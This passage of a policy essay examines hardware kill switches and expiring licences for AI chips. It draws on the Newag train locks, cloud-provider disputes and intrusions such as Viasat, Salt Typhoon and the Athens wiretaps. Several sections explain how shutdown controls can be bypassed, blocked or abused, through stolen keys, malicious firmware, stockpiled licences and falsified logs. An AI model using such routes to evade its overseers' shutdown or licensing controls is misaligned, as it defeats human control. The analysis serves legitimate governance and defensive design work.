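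The researchers said they had found deliberate locks. According to the Greek newspaper Naftemporiki, one lock disabled a train if its satellite receiver showed that it had stood for days at any of several listed workshops, which belonged to SPS and similar companies and included one still under construction. Another lock responded to replacement parts whose serial numbers the manufacturer had not approved. CNews, a Russian technology site, also reports locks that depended on the date or on how long a train had stood idle, and an undocumented combination of buttons in the cab that released the train. Later versions of the software lacked this combination. The researchers also found a mobile-network unit that reported on the locks and, in some cases, seemed able to trigger one remotely. Rollingstock World reports that several trains failed to start after 21 November 2022 for no apparent reason.

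Newag says it never put intentional faults into its software and calls the allegation slander by competitors, according to Railway Technology's *The story of the great Polish train hack*. Its president suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the software, and the company said the operator wanted to avoid contractual penalties. Newag also said remote intervention was practically impossible.

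The researchers' evidence is detailed, and they published it under their own names. A former head of the railway told Gazeta Prawna, in *Afera z impulsami zaszkodzi nie tylko Newagowi?*, that the consulting firm Deloitte had audited the copying of the code from the trains. An audit makes it harder to claim that someone altered the copies, but it can't establish who first put the code on the trains. The locks as described would have hurt SPS and brought work back to Newag, so sabotage by one of Newag's competitors is the less likely explanation. Janusz Cieszyński, a former digital affairs minister, also backed the researchers' account.

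No court has settled the matter. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) reported in March that Newag was suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector in two courts, and that both cases were undecided. In Warsaw it sought more than 6.4 million złoty for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk more than 5.1 million, mainly for damage to its reputation. Poland's competition office had opened an inquiry into Newag's practices, but no finding had been reported. The rail regulator said in 2023 that it did not have authority over the matter, according to Radio Kraków.

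Newag's shares fell 17 per cent after the disclosure, according to Novinky's *Tajemné poruchy lokomotiv v Polsku rozkryli hackeři*. But the commercial damage seems to have been limited. In September 2026 the state operator PKP Intercity ordered 32 more Newag locomotives under an existing contract, bringing its value to about 2.8 billion złoty, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nowe lokomotywy dla PKP Intercity. Będą jeździć także do Berlina i Wiednia*.

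If the allegation is true, the locks stopped SPS's work and made it look incompetent. Newag had said that outside workshops lacked the tools and skills for these trains. In its published position, Newag (2025) also calls for the immediate withdrawal of any train with unauthorised software changes until a holder of the software licence has checked it. The safety concern may be sincere, but such a rule would let the manufacturer, or a firm it had licensed, decide when trains repaired by its competitors could run again.

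For chips, the obvious remedy is to have a body that sells no chips issue the licences, so that the designer can't withhold a renewal. But the designer would still write the firmware, and the alleged locks on the trains were in similar software. Michał Beim, a Polish transport expert, suggested depositing train code with the rail regulator. Depositing chip firmware would help if the body holding it had the power and staff to examine it, and if chip owners could check that their hardware ran the deposited version.

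Open standards would let a buyer switch to another designer's chips without changing the licensing system. That would give designers a reason to behave well over several years, but a buyer could not replace 100,000 chips during a week-long shutdown. Rollingstock World reports that Newag later offered operators a free software licence, with the right to sublicense, so that they could restore the version in use when they bought their trains. A chip owner with the same freedom could remove the kill switch. A workable compromise is to let owners and their researchers read and test the firmware while the chip continues to accept only signed versions. The lawsuits against Dragon Sector suggest that those researchers would also need legal protection.

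### A landlord that builds its own models

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the competing Grok models. Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Fortune (2026) noted that the formal announcement contained no such clause. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic.

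SpaceX may not need a safety reason to take its chips back from Anthropic. Musk later said that the lease ran for 180 days, after which either side could end it with 90 days' notice, and that SpaceX had wanted the short term. According to Quartz (2026), earlier reports had described an agreement until May 2029 at $1.25 billion a month. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short term lets SpaceX take the chips back if Grok needs them. Ordinary notice would give Anthropic three months to move. A right to reclaim the chips on safety grounds, if enforceable, is more dangerous because it could remove that time.

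A company that rents chips to a competitor has some reason not to shut it down, because it could lose the rent. Suppose that A, from the earlier example, also rents chips to B for $50 million a week, and that B leaves after the shutdown. If A takes four weeks to find another customer, it loses $200 million in rent, more than the $186 million it gained. When chips are scarce, though, A can find another customer in days or use the chips for its own models, so it no longer has this reason for restraint.

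Forbidding cloud providers to build models would remove their conflict of interest, but it would mean breaking up some of the largest technology companies. A narrower rule would let a provider report a danger but allow only the authority to shut down a customer without notice. The provider also could not use the freed chips itself until an independent review ended. The expense of idle chips would discourage false alarms, but it would also make providers slower to report real dangers, so the authority should pay for the idle time when the review finds that the danger was real.

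### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX was the target in a similar dispute three months later. In August 2026 it completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a coding tool that offers customers models from several developers. On 28 August OpenAI announced, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the cutoff and said it would provide no new models before then. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided.

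OpenAI said it could not be sure SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cited a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* explains that the admission concerned distillation. OpenAI and Musk were also competitors who had just fought a lawsuit.

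The threatened damage was modest. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models made up about 5 per cent of Cursor's model traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models on Cursor. Customers could have kept using OpenAI's models for some tasks by connecting their own accounts or installing OpenAI's coding extension, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

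The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced an agreement with SpaceX to keep its models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement added access to Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model, and stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. The companies did not publish the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that OpenAI did not explain its change of mind and that the new protections remain vague.

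OpenAI openly withdrew service under a contract, giving its reasons and 11 weeks' notice, and there is no proof that it meant to sabotage a competitor. It may have acted because it feared distillation, against which it obtained better protection, or to bargain with a competitor, or for both reasons. The outcome fits either motive equally well. Cursor could wait for an agreement because it had other suppliers. The owner of a data centre full of chips controlled by a single switch would have much less room to bargain.

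### Contractors, reports and triggers

A shutdown authority would need contractors to keep its records of chips, run its monitoring software and test suspect models. The companies best able to do this work are often AI companies or their suppliers. Such a contractor could investigate a competitor's incidents promptly and its own customers' incidents slowly. Even if it never misreported anything, it would learn from the licence records how many chips a competitor runs and when that competitor starts a large training run. The authority can exclude companies that sell AI models or chips from this work, and can assign the records and the testing to different contractors. These safeguards will cost more and may result in worse technical work.

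Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid among the companies. By December 2026, SpaceX was renting chips to Anthropic, buying models from OpenAI and competing with both. A rule that bars competitors from decisions about each other should therefore also cover investors, suppliers and large customers. It can still let barred companies submit written evidence, because they may be the only ones who understand the fault.

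Companies could also influence the trigger, the rule for when a shutdown may happen. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. A company that stands to gain a great deal will spend heavily to shape a rule, while the many people who each lose a little will take little interest in it. One of his examples was American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, which protected roads but also shielded railways from competition. Stigler found that the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks hardly competed with trains.

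A company could also use a limit on training compute against a competitor. Suppose that company A's best model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train and company B's next one needs 8 × 10²⁵. A's experts could recommend a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ and give honest safety reasons for it. Publishing their advice and their employer's interests would help outsiders notice that the limit blocks B's model but not A's, but it would not help the authority determine the right limit.

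Incident reports are harder to police because a harmful report can be true. US law already makes it a crime to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material, but that does not cover a company that reports its competitor's jailbreak and keeps quiet about the same weakness in its own model. Heavier penalties for mistakes would mainly silence people who were unsure but right. A better check is to run the same test on every comparable model, including the reporter's, before or immediately after any shutdown. In the June case, this would have tested Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same thing. Some companies would report less if each report exposed their own models to testing, so the authority would also need to test models that nobody has complained about.

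### The limits of antitrust law

American antitrust law gives little protection against a competitor that works through the government. In *Noerr* (1961), truck operators sued railways over a publicity campaign that helped persuade the governor of Pennsylvania to veto a bill allowing heavier trucks. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, does not forbid companies to seek government action, even when they want to hurt competitors. It later limited the exception for sham petitions to those that are objectively baseless and are meant to hurt a competitor through the government's process rather than its outcome. Deliberate lies in a formal proceeding may also lose protection, but the courts have not settled when. A company that exaggerated a real jailbreak in a report to the government would probably be protected.

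The law applies more easily to private conduct, such as a chip designer secretly slowing a competitor's hardware. It is weaker against open refusals to supply, because American courts seldom force a company to deal with a competitor. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld liability against a company that had ended a long and apparently profitable arrangement with a smaller company, but in *Trinko* (2004) it described that case as near the outer limit of liability.

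A successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses. In the earlier example, if B has the same margin as A, it loses $100 million of profit during the week and at least $156 million over the following year. Three times that total is $768 million. If A has a one in ten chance of having to pay, it expects to lose about $77 million against a gain of $186 million, so the shutdown is still profitable. The damages would deter A only if the chance of having to pay rose above 186 ÷ 768, about one in four.

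## Infiltration of the people, keys and networks that run the switch

A company that exaggerates a report about its competitor still has to convince officials to order a shutdown, but an intruder inside the shutdown system can bypass them. The intruder could trigger or block a shutdown, and could also read the authority's records to learn whom it is investigating.

### From the decision to the chip

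The command path starts with the authority's staff. A foreign service can recruit an analyst to warn it of coming orders or delay an investigation, or a technician to give others access to the keys. Recruiters first need to know who does what. In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed to have data on almost all FBI agents and on job applicants. *The FBI Data Breach Is a Counterintelligence Disaster* (Sherman, 2026) notes that the FBI had earlier warned that the group may exaggerate. But *Stolen FBI data reveals employees’ roles in intelligence and surveillance* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the stolen files identify analysts who work on China, Russia and electronic surveillance. A shutdown authority would employ far fewer people than the FBI, so a similar theft could expose everyone who handles its keys.

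Honest staff can still issue a bad order if someone gives them false evidence. In November 2021 attackers took over an FBI notification system and used genuine FBI addresses to send more than 100,000 emails about a fake cyberattack, according to TechRadar's *FBI says its investigating claims its systems were compromised*. A forged alarm about an AI system could lead keyholders to sign a stop order in good faith. An intruder could also delete evidence of a real danger. Attackers also target official records. In November 2026 the FBI was investigating an apparent hack of a national law enforcement database that it maintains, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Investigating Apparent Hack of Its Key National Criminal Justice Database* (2026).

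An intruder with enough stolen keys doesn't have to deceive anyone. The owners may not notice the theft, because they still have their copies. An intruder who wants to block a genuine order can destroy keys instead.

The system that delivers firmware updates may be more useful to an intruder than the keys, because a malicious update can make chips accept an extra key or ignore every stop order. The chip designer normally signs these updates, not the shutdown authority. Even if seven countries guarded their keys perfectly, the switch would still depend on the designer's engineering department protecting the key that signs updates.

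An intruder who controls the network that carries commands to the chips can block those commands but can't forge signed ones. Chips can also reject resent commands if each command carries a serial number and an expiry time. If the chips run until they receive a stop order, blocking that order keeps a system running when it ought to stop. Blocking has the opposite effect on chips that need an expiring licence, because they shut down without renewals, even if the intruder has no key.

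Data centre operators also restart, update and configure machines over their own management networks. Ordinary management commands don't need a keyholder's signature, so an attacker who reaches such a network might not need the kill switch.

### Viasat, 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers used a management network to disable tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The modems connected homes and businesses to KA-SAT, a broadband satellite owned by the American company Viasat. The United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States attributed the attack to Russia, according to BTW Media's *Viasat KA-SAT and the satellite outage that exposed wartime dependency*.

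Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* describes how the attackers got in through a misconfigured remote-access device. They moved through the management network to the part that controls the modems and sent legitimate management commands to many of them at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. From about 4:15 am UTC, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within 45 minutes. The attack hit most of the modems previously active in Ukraine and interrupted the remote control of 5,800 wind turbines.

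Viasat says it found no evidence that the attackers used its normal firmware update process. Researchers at the security firm SentinelOne later analysed a program that erases modems, which Viasat confirmed was consistent with the attack. BTW Media notes that Viasat's overview is not a complete forensic report, so the public record of how the attack worked is incomplete.

The attackers disabled Viasat's modems with ordinary management commands. Viasat had never built a kill switch for the modems, so the attack weakens the claim that equipment is safe as long as nobody adds one. But the damage was confined to one part of the network, which a subsidiary of the satellite's previous owner ran. Viasat directly managed its government customers and its mobility customers, such as those in aviation, and they kept their service. A global switch that reached every operator's chips through one system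 would remove that kind of boundary.

### Salt Typhoon

Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) has required American phone companies to design their networks so that police and intelligence agencies can carry out wiretaps. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon breached at least nine major American telecommunications and broadband providers. At several of them it reached the systems that hold wiretap requests. The wider campaign targeted about 80 countries, and the FBI told at least 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems, according to *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (Defense One, 2025).

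The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered requests. A foreign intelligence service could use such records to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching. The intrusions had begun by 2019, but American investigators only started work on them in late spring 2024. Many of the breached systems lacked proper logs, and in December 2024 officials still could not say for certain the hackers were gone.

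People disagree about how much the wiretap law is to blame. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation in Washington, wrote that the hack succeeded by exploiting the system that CALEA requires. A senior FBI official said in Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the hackers had reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them. At two companies, the official said, they had explored other parts of the network first. The FBI depends on wiretaps and so has an interest in defending them, but its account rests on forensic work. If this account is right, the law didn't let the hackers in, but it did put valuable wiretap systems within their reach.

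In February 2026 the FBI also noticed intruders in its own system for storing the results of court-authorised monitoring of calls and internet activity. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that they entered through an outside vendor. Several news organisations reported that officials suspected China.

### Athens, 2004–05

For about seven months, intruders used a wiretapping function in the Vodafone Greece network to tap roughly 100 mobile phones, including those of the prime minister, his wife and several ministers. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis) reconstructs the case from parliamentary testimony and technical documents. Vodafone's telephone exchanges, made by Ericsson, contained software that could copy a call to a second line for the police. Ericsson also sold a program that managed these taps and recorded every request. Vodafone had not bought that program, but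 an upgrade in early 2003 had installed the tapping software. The exchanges could therefore tap phones without keeping the usual records.

The intruders added the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code to four exchanges. The code sent copies of the calls to the intruders' own phones and hid itself from the technicians' routine checks. Nobody noticed until 24 January 2005, when the intruders updated their code and accidentally stopped some text messages from arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and reported the rogue software to Vodafone on 4 March.

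Vodafone's chief executive had the software removed within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. The company also lost much of the evidence. The exchanges kept their transaction logs for only five days, an upgrade wiped the records of who had logged in, and Vodafone destroyed the visitors' books for the relevant period when their six-month retention period ended. The Greek communications privacy authority fined Vodafone €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis think help from an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence that the intruders had any.

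### How far the comparison goes

Salt Typhoon and the Athens case show that access built for the police also attracts intruders. Spinellis recounts that after Athens, the security researcher Matt Blaze drew this conclusion about interception functions in general. Steven Bellovin, another security researcher, agreed but put more weight on logs and procedures. The Athens evidence supports both views. The intruders could use the tapping software because an upgrade had installed it, and they stayed hidden because nobody could compare the active taps with those a court had ordered.

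Both cases also show how long an intruder can go unnoticed. A spy who gained access to a kill switch might keep that access for years without using it, and the authority would have no outage to investigate.

These cases can't be used to estimate the probability that someone would break into a kill switch, because breaches become public while the years in which a wiretap system works properly do not. They may understate the risk, since a wiretapper has to stay inside a network for as long as they want to listen, while a saboteur needs to succeed only once. They may also overstate it, since the main protection that designers propose for a compute switch is to require signatures from several independent organisations, and no published account of the three attacks describes a command that needed them.

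### Nvidia and the case against any switch

At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over the H20, a chip the company sold in China. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*, the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips contained mature technology for tracking their location and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied this, and its chief security officer, David Reber, then argued against such mechanisms in general in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

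Reber called a built-in switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He argued that good security uses several layers so that no single fault can bring down a system, whereas a kill switch deliberately creates such a fault. He contrasted the switch, which chip owners could not remove, with a phone's remote wipe function, which the user controls and can leave off. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 encryption chip to which the US government would have held spare keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it.

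Nvidia had money at stake, since it had expected to write down up to $5.5 billion because of American restrictions on the H20 and had just announced that it would resume sales to China. That doesn't make its argument wrong, though part of the argument applies only to secret mechanisms. Reber wrote that no secret backdoor is a good one, but an authority could publish the design of a kill switch and invite researchers to attack it. The objection to a single point of failure would still apply to a published design, because everyone would still depend on the switch.

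Critics of the AI Kill Switch Act made a similar case in 2026. The bill would require developers of powerful AI systems to keep the ability to restrict, throttle, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), written by lawyers and technologists, warned that this would create new dangers for infrastructure that the economy depends on. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that officials were much more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it.

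The security objection is weaker against this bill than against a switch built into chips. A developer that runs a model on its own machines can already turn it off, so requiring it to keep that ability gives an intruder little more to steal. The government would send an order, and the company would carry it out. A chip-level switch would add a new remote command to machines in many countries, and any flaw in it would exist in all of them.

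Whether the switch is worth the extra vulnerability depends on what it could prevent. Suppose a false worldwide shutdown would cost $50 billion and an intruder has a 2 per cent chance of causing one in any year. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, and the chance of at least one false shutdown in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. If the switch also had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing a $10 trillion disaster, its expected benefit would equal that loss.

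All these figures are invented, and the real ones are unknown, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who expects AI disasters and thinks a switch would work in one can accept a considerable risk of intrusion. Thierer doubts that it would work, so to him almost any added risk is too much. Intrusion could also reduce the switch's benefit, because the same access that could cause a false shutdown could disable the switch in a real emergency.

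### Offline keys, narrow commands and reversible effects

Defenders of a switch can reply that a good design would leave an intruder with little to gain. It would keep the keys offline, limit each command to a few chips for a short time, and make sure the chips work normally again afterwards.

Offline storage is the most convincing part of this reply. Nobody can copy a key over the internet from a device that never connects to it. An attacker would have to reach the device physically, recruit someone who uses it, or trick the keyholder into signing the wrong command. But this protects only commands that need those keys. The attackers in the Viasat case used commands already available on the management network, and a well-guarded key for some other command would not have stopped them. Offline keys also delay a real emergency order while people travel to the devices, unless they stay near them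 around the clock.

Narrow commands help if the chip itself enforces the limits. Suppose each command can stop at most 1,000 chips for 24 hours. A person who has to approve each command by hand would need 1,000 approvals to stop a million chips, which gives others time to notice. A thief who has copied the keys onto a computer could sign all 1,000 commands in seconds. The chips would need another rule that limits how many can stop in a day, but a false firmware update could remove that rule.

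The Viasat attack tests the claim that a shutdown's effects are reversible. The company found no physical damage, and a factory reset could fully restore a modem, but it still shipped nearly 30,000 replacements because a new modem was the fastest way to get many customers back online. A reset should be easier in a data centre with technicians on site than in thousands of homes, but spare AI chips are much scarcer than spare modems. A training run can resume from its last saved copy, but a hospital that lost an AI service for a day can't undo that day's disruption. Someone who still holds the stolen keys can also stop the chips again as soon as they restart.

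Together, the three measures would make a remote attack harder and shorten its effects. They do much less against false evidence, a disloyal engineer or a malicious update, which need separate defences.

### Defences along the path

The authority should vet staff before hiring them and at intervals afterwards, looking for debts, threats and undisclosed contacts with governments or AI companies. In an international body, no single government should do the vetting, because it could approve its own agents. Contractors need the same checks, as the vendor's role in the FBI breach suggests. The authority should also protect lists of who does which job as carefully as it protects the keys.

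Rotation limits how long an infiltrator can use a recruited employee, and a successor may notice what the last person hid. But it also lets more people see the system. If ten people hold sensitive posts and each serves two years, 50 people will have held them over a decade. Access must therefore end on the day someone leaves, and the job should never require knowing a secret that the person could take with them.

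Each keyholder can keep its key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs messages without revealing the key. The device should stay in a guarded room, disconnected from any network. It should also show the full command on its own screen, because a compromised computer could otherwise display an order to stop one cluster while submitting an order to stop a thousand. Keyholders also need a spare device in another location, since a fire that destroyed their only one would leave them unable to sign.

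**Two-person rules.** A two-person rule requires a second employee to be present and to approve the action whenever anyone opens the key room, signs a command or changes the records. This guards against one technician in each country misusing that country's key, which dividing the keys among countries does not prevent. If a foreign service had a 5 per cent chance of recruiting any given employee, and the chances were independent, it would have a 0.25 per cent chance of recruiting both members of a pair. The real chance is higher if the first recruit can tell the service about the second one's debts, or if both report to the same corrupt manager. Pairing people from different departments at short notice brings it closer to 0.25 per cent.

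The people and computers that collect evidence of an incident should share no accounts, administrators or networks with those that send commands. An intruder would then have to break into both to fake an emergency and act on it. Before signing, keyholders should confirm the evidence through a second channel, for example by calling the data centre on a number they already have. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, security agencies from several countries similarly advised phone companies to manage their equipment from a network completely isolated from the operational one.

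A separate computer should also compare the orders that keyholders approved with the chips that stopped. Prevelakis and Spinellis recommend this kind of independent monitoring because rogue software can falsify the records of the machine it runs on. The separate computer should keep its logs for years, and nobody who operates the switch should be able to delete them.

**Firmware review.** Reviewers who work for neither the designer nor the authority should read the source code, compile it themselves and check that chips in data centres run the same version. They should use their own equipment for that check, because Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders' software in Athens falsified the checks that should have revealed it. Reviewers should also have unused functions removed, because the Athens intruders relied on one that the phone company had never ordered. Any update that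 affects the switch should require the keyholders' signatures as well as the designer's.

A review achieves little if nobody has to act on it. In June 2022 a report commissioned by CISA warned of major structural weaknesses in American phone networks. Gallagher reports that the agency kept it from the public for four years and that the government did not address its findings. Former officials say that Salt Typhoon did not get in through one of the main weaknesses the report described, so publication might not have prevented those breaches. Still, the reviewers of a kill switch should report to a body that can order repairs by a deadline, and they should publish their findings once the repairs are done.

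**Key replacement.** When a keyholder suspects theft, the authority must send every chip a command to reject the old key and accept a new one. If the ordinary keys can authorise that change, a thief who holds enough of them can replace the rest and lock the authority out. The chips should therefore accept replacements only with separate recovery keys, which keyholders store elsewhere and use for nothing else. Chips that are switched off or disconnected will not receive the command. If 1 per cent of five million chips were out of reach, 50,000 would still accept the stolen key, so the authority needs a list of these chips and a way to update them before they reconnect.

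Investigators and operators will disagree about when to replace stolen keys. In Athens, the police might have caught the intruders if Vodafone had left their software running and monitored it. But waiting to replace a kill switch's keys gives the intruder time to use them. The authority should copy the logs and replace the keys at once, even if that warns the intruder. It should generate the new keys on equipment that has never been connected to the compromised network.

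## Designing the off mechanism: stop orders, expiring licences and fixed rules

How much harm someone can do with a kill switch's keys depends on how the chips respond to a signed message and what they do when no message comes. Designers can make chips that run until a stop order halts them, run only while they hold an unexpired licence, or enforce rules that several parties agreed beforehand.

### Stop orders

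To issue a stop order, the authority writes a command that states which chips should halt, how long they should stay off and when the command itself expires. The keyholders sign it, and the authority sends it to the data centre over a network. Each named chip checks that the command is genuine and new, then halts. It starts again when the shutdown period ends or the keyholders sign a release.

Anyone who controls enough keys can misuse stop orders, and the chips stop before their owner can object. But the abuser has to send an order, so if the keyholders disagree, fall ill or lose their keys, the chips keep running. A stop order can also leave evidence if the chip passes the signed command to its owner, who can then show it to a court.

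The main weakness of a stop order is that it may not reach the chips. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, offline chips in an unknown location. A company that serves customers over the internet has to stay connected, so an order is much more likely to reach it than to reach a hidden training cluster. Stop orders therefore work best against the owners who are easiest to find, including those who have done nothing wrong.

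### Expiring licences

A chip with an expiring licence stops by default, so nobody has to find it or send it anything to make it stop. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes such licences as temporary passwords that each unlock a set amount of computing. When the chip has done that much work, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another licence.

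Petrie gives the most detailed design. It scatters thousands of small circuits called security blocks across each chip. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, such as adding numbers or routing data from one part of the chip to another. Each block then works through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once, and the chip sends this number to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
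2. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block halts the operation it controls, and the chip can no longer compute correctly.

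The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The random number stops an owner from reusing an old licence. It has 128 binary digits, so even after 36 trillion licences the chance that a new number matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. With that many blocks, someone trying to run the chip without permission would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip.

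Petrie is mainly concerned with unauthorised use, but he also requires that nobody be able to exploit the blocks to stop legitimate work, leak data or alter results. He leaves open who should authorise the chips, but suggests national regulators or the countries that belong to an agreement.

Someone who steals the licence keys can keep chips running that should stop but, unlike someone who steals the keys for stop orders, cannot shut any down. Destroying the keys is more dangerous, because every chip that depends on them would use up its allowance and then never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. He also builds the public key permanently into the chip so that nobody can substitute their own. This prevents the authority from replacing a stolen key, however, and would make the recovery keys described earlier useless. He partially addresses this by using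 different keys for different batches of chips.

The number of signatures creates another difficulty. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks on each chip and two licences a day for each block, which comes to 200 million signatures a day for 100,000 chips. No keyholder can read and approve each of them on the screen of an offline device, so a computer would have to sign them automatically. An intruder who gained access to that computer could cut off a company without the keys, by removing the company's chips from the list of those due for renewal.

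Licences add a new way to abuse the mechanism, because countries can shut chips down by refusing to renew them. In the earlier example, where five of seven countries had to sign, the three that could block a stop order could also block a renewal. They don't have to accuse anyone, because they can blame a backlog or an unfinished review. A strike at the authority or a long network failure would have the same effect. To allow for network failures, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

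A separate licensing body would not fully prevent a chip designer from delaying a competitor's licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, also wants to keep manufacturers out of licensing decisions, but suggests they could distribute approved licences from their existing servers. A designer that distributes licences could still deliver them late and blame a technical fault.

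### How long a refusal takes to work

Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips around the clock on 30-day licences, with renewals spread evenly. About 3,333 chips then need a new licence each day. If the authority stops signing, that many chips halt each day until none are left running. With 180-day licences, only about 556 halt each day. The table also shows the case where the company already holds enough signed licences to run every chip for a further 90 days.

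| Days after the authority stops signing | 30-day allowance | 180-day allowance |
|---|---|---|
| First chips halt | 1 | 1 |
| Half have halted | 15 | 90 |
| All have halted | 30 | 180 |
| First chips halt, with a 90-day reserve | 91 | 91 |
| Half have halted, with the reserve | 105 | 180 |
| All have halted, with the reserve | 120 | 270 |

If a court took three weeks to overturn an abusive refusal, the company would have lost 70,000 chips under the 30-day scheme but fewer than 12,000 under the 180-day one. However, the company would lose chips at the same rate after a justified refusal, so the 180-day scheme would give a company training a dangerous model up to six months to finish.

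A single training run may be disrupted much sooner than the table suggests, since a few missing chips can stall the rest. The company could avoid this by topping up every chip to the 30-day maximum each day, so that all of them would run for nearly a month after a refusal. With 1,000 blocks on each chip, the authority would then have to sign 100 million licences a day instead of 3.3 million.

Restarting a chip also resets its allowance to zero, so a state that controls both the licences and the electricity could refuse renewals, cut the power and wipe out a 180-day allowance at once. Inspectors with a good reason to stop the chips could do the same by restarting the machines. The allowance measures work rather than calendar time, so a 30-day licence lasts 60 days on a chip that runs half the time.

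With Petrie's random numbers, licences can't be signed in advance and kept in reserve, because the authority can't sign a licence for a number that the chip has not yet generated. Petrie's earlier design does allow a reserve, and it could be installed on some existing chips through a firmware update. In that design, each licence names one chip, carries its own number and permits a fixed count of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. His example permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on a chip running at 1.4 billion cycles a second. The chip accepts only licences numbered higher than any it has used, so its owner can store several and use them in order.

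The 2024 design lets owners store licences to prevent needless interruptions, but the paper also lists stockpiling as a possible attack, because an owner could keep running chips after the regulator has stopped approving licences. It suggests making chips prove that they have used their old licences before the regulator issues more. If companies hold their own reserves, any reserve that protects an innocent company for 90 days also lets a guilty one keep operating for 90 days.

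An independent custodian, such as a body that answers to a court, could hold it instead. In the example, the custodian would keep 300,000 licences, three for each chip, and release them only if it found a refusal unjustified. A justified refusal would still stop every chip within 30 days. A corrupt custodian could extend a dangerous run by 90 days but could not create more licences. This arrangement protects a company only if the custodian can decide within days, and it does not help with a chip whose random numbers prevent licences from being signed in advance.

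Neither allowance is short enough for an emergency. The most useful design for a real authority is probably to combine licences of a month or more, which would eventually stop hidden chips, with stop orders for urgent cases at known sites. But abusers could then misuse either mechanism, so the stop order needs its own keys and stricter conditions for using them.

### Rules agreed beforehand

Stop orders and licences both let an authority make a fresh decision about a particular company. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes hardware that enforces general rules, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed, tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that reads everything passing in and out and can block operations that break a rule.

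A limit on training shows how a fixed rule would work. Each processor records how much computing went into an intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt when it sends the result to another processor. Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ operations and a processor is about to combine three results that took 4 × 10²⁴, 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the processor blocks the step. It does this without contacting a regulator or identifying its owner, and there is no command an official could send to hurt a particular company.

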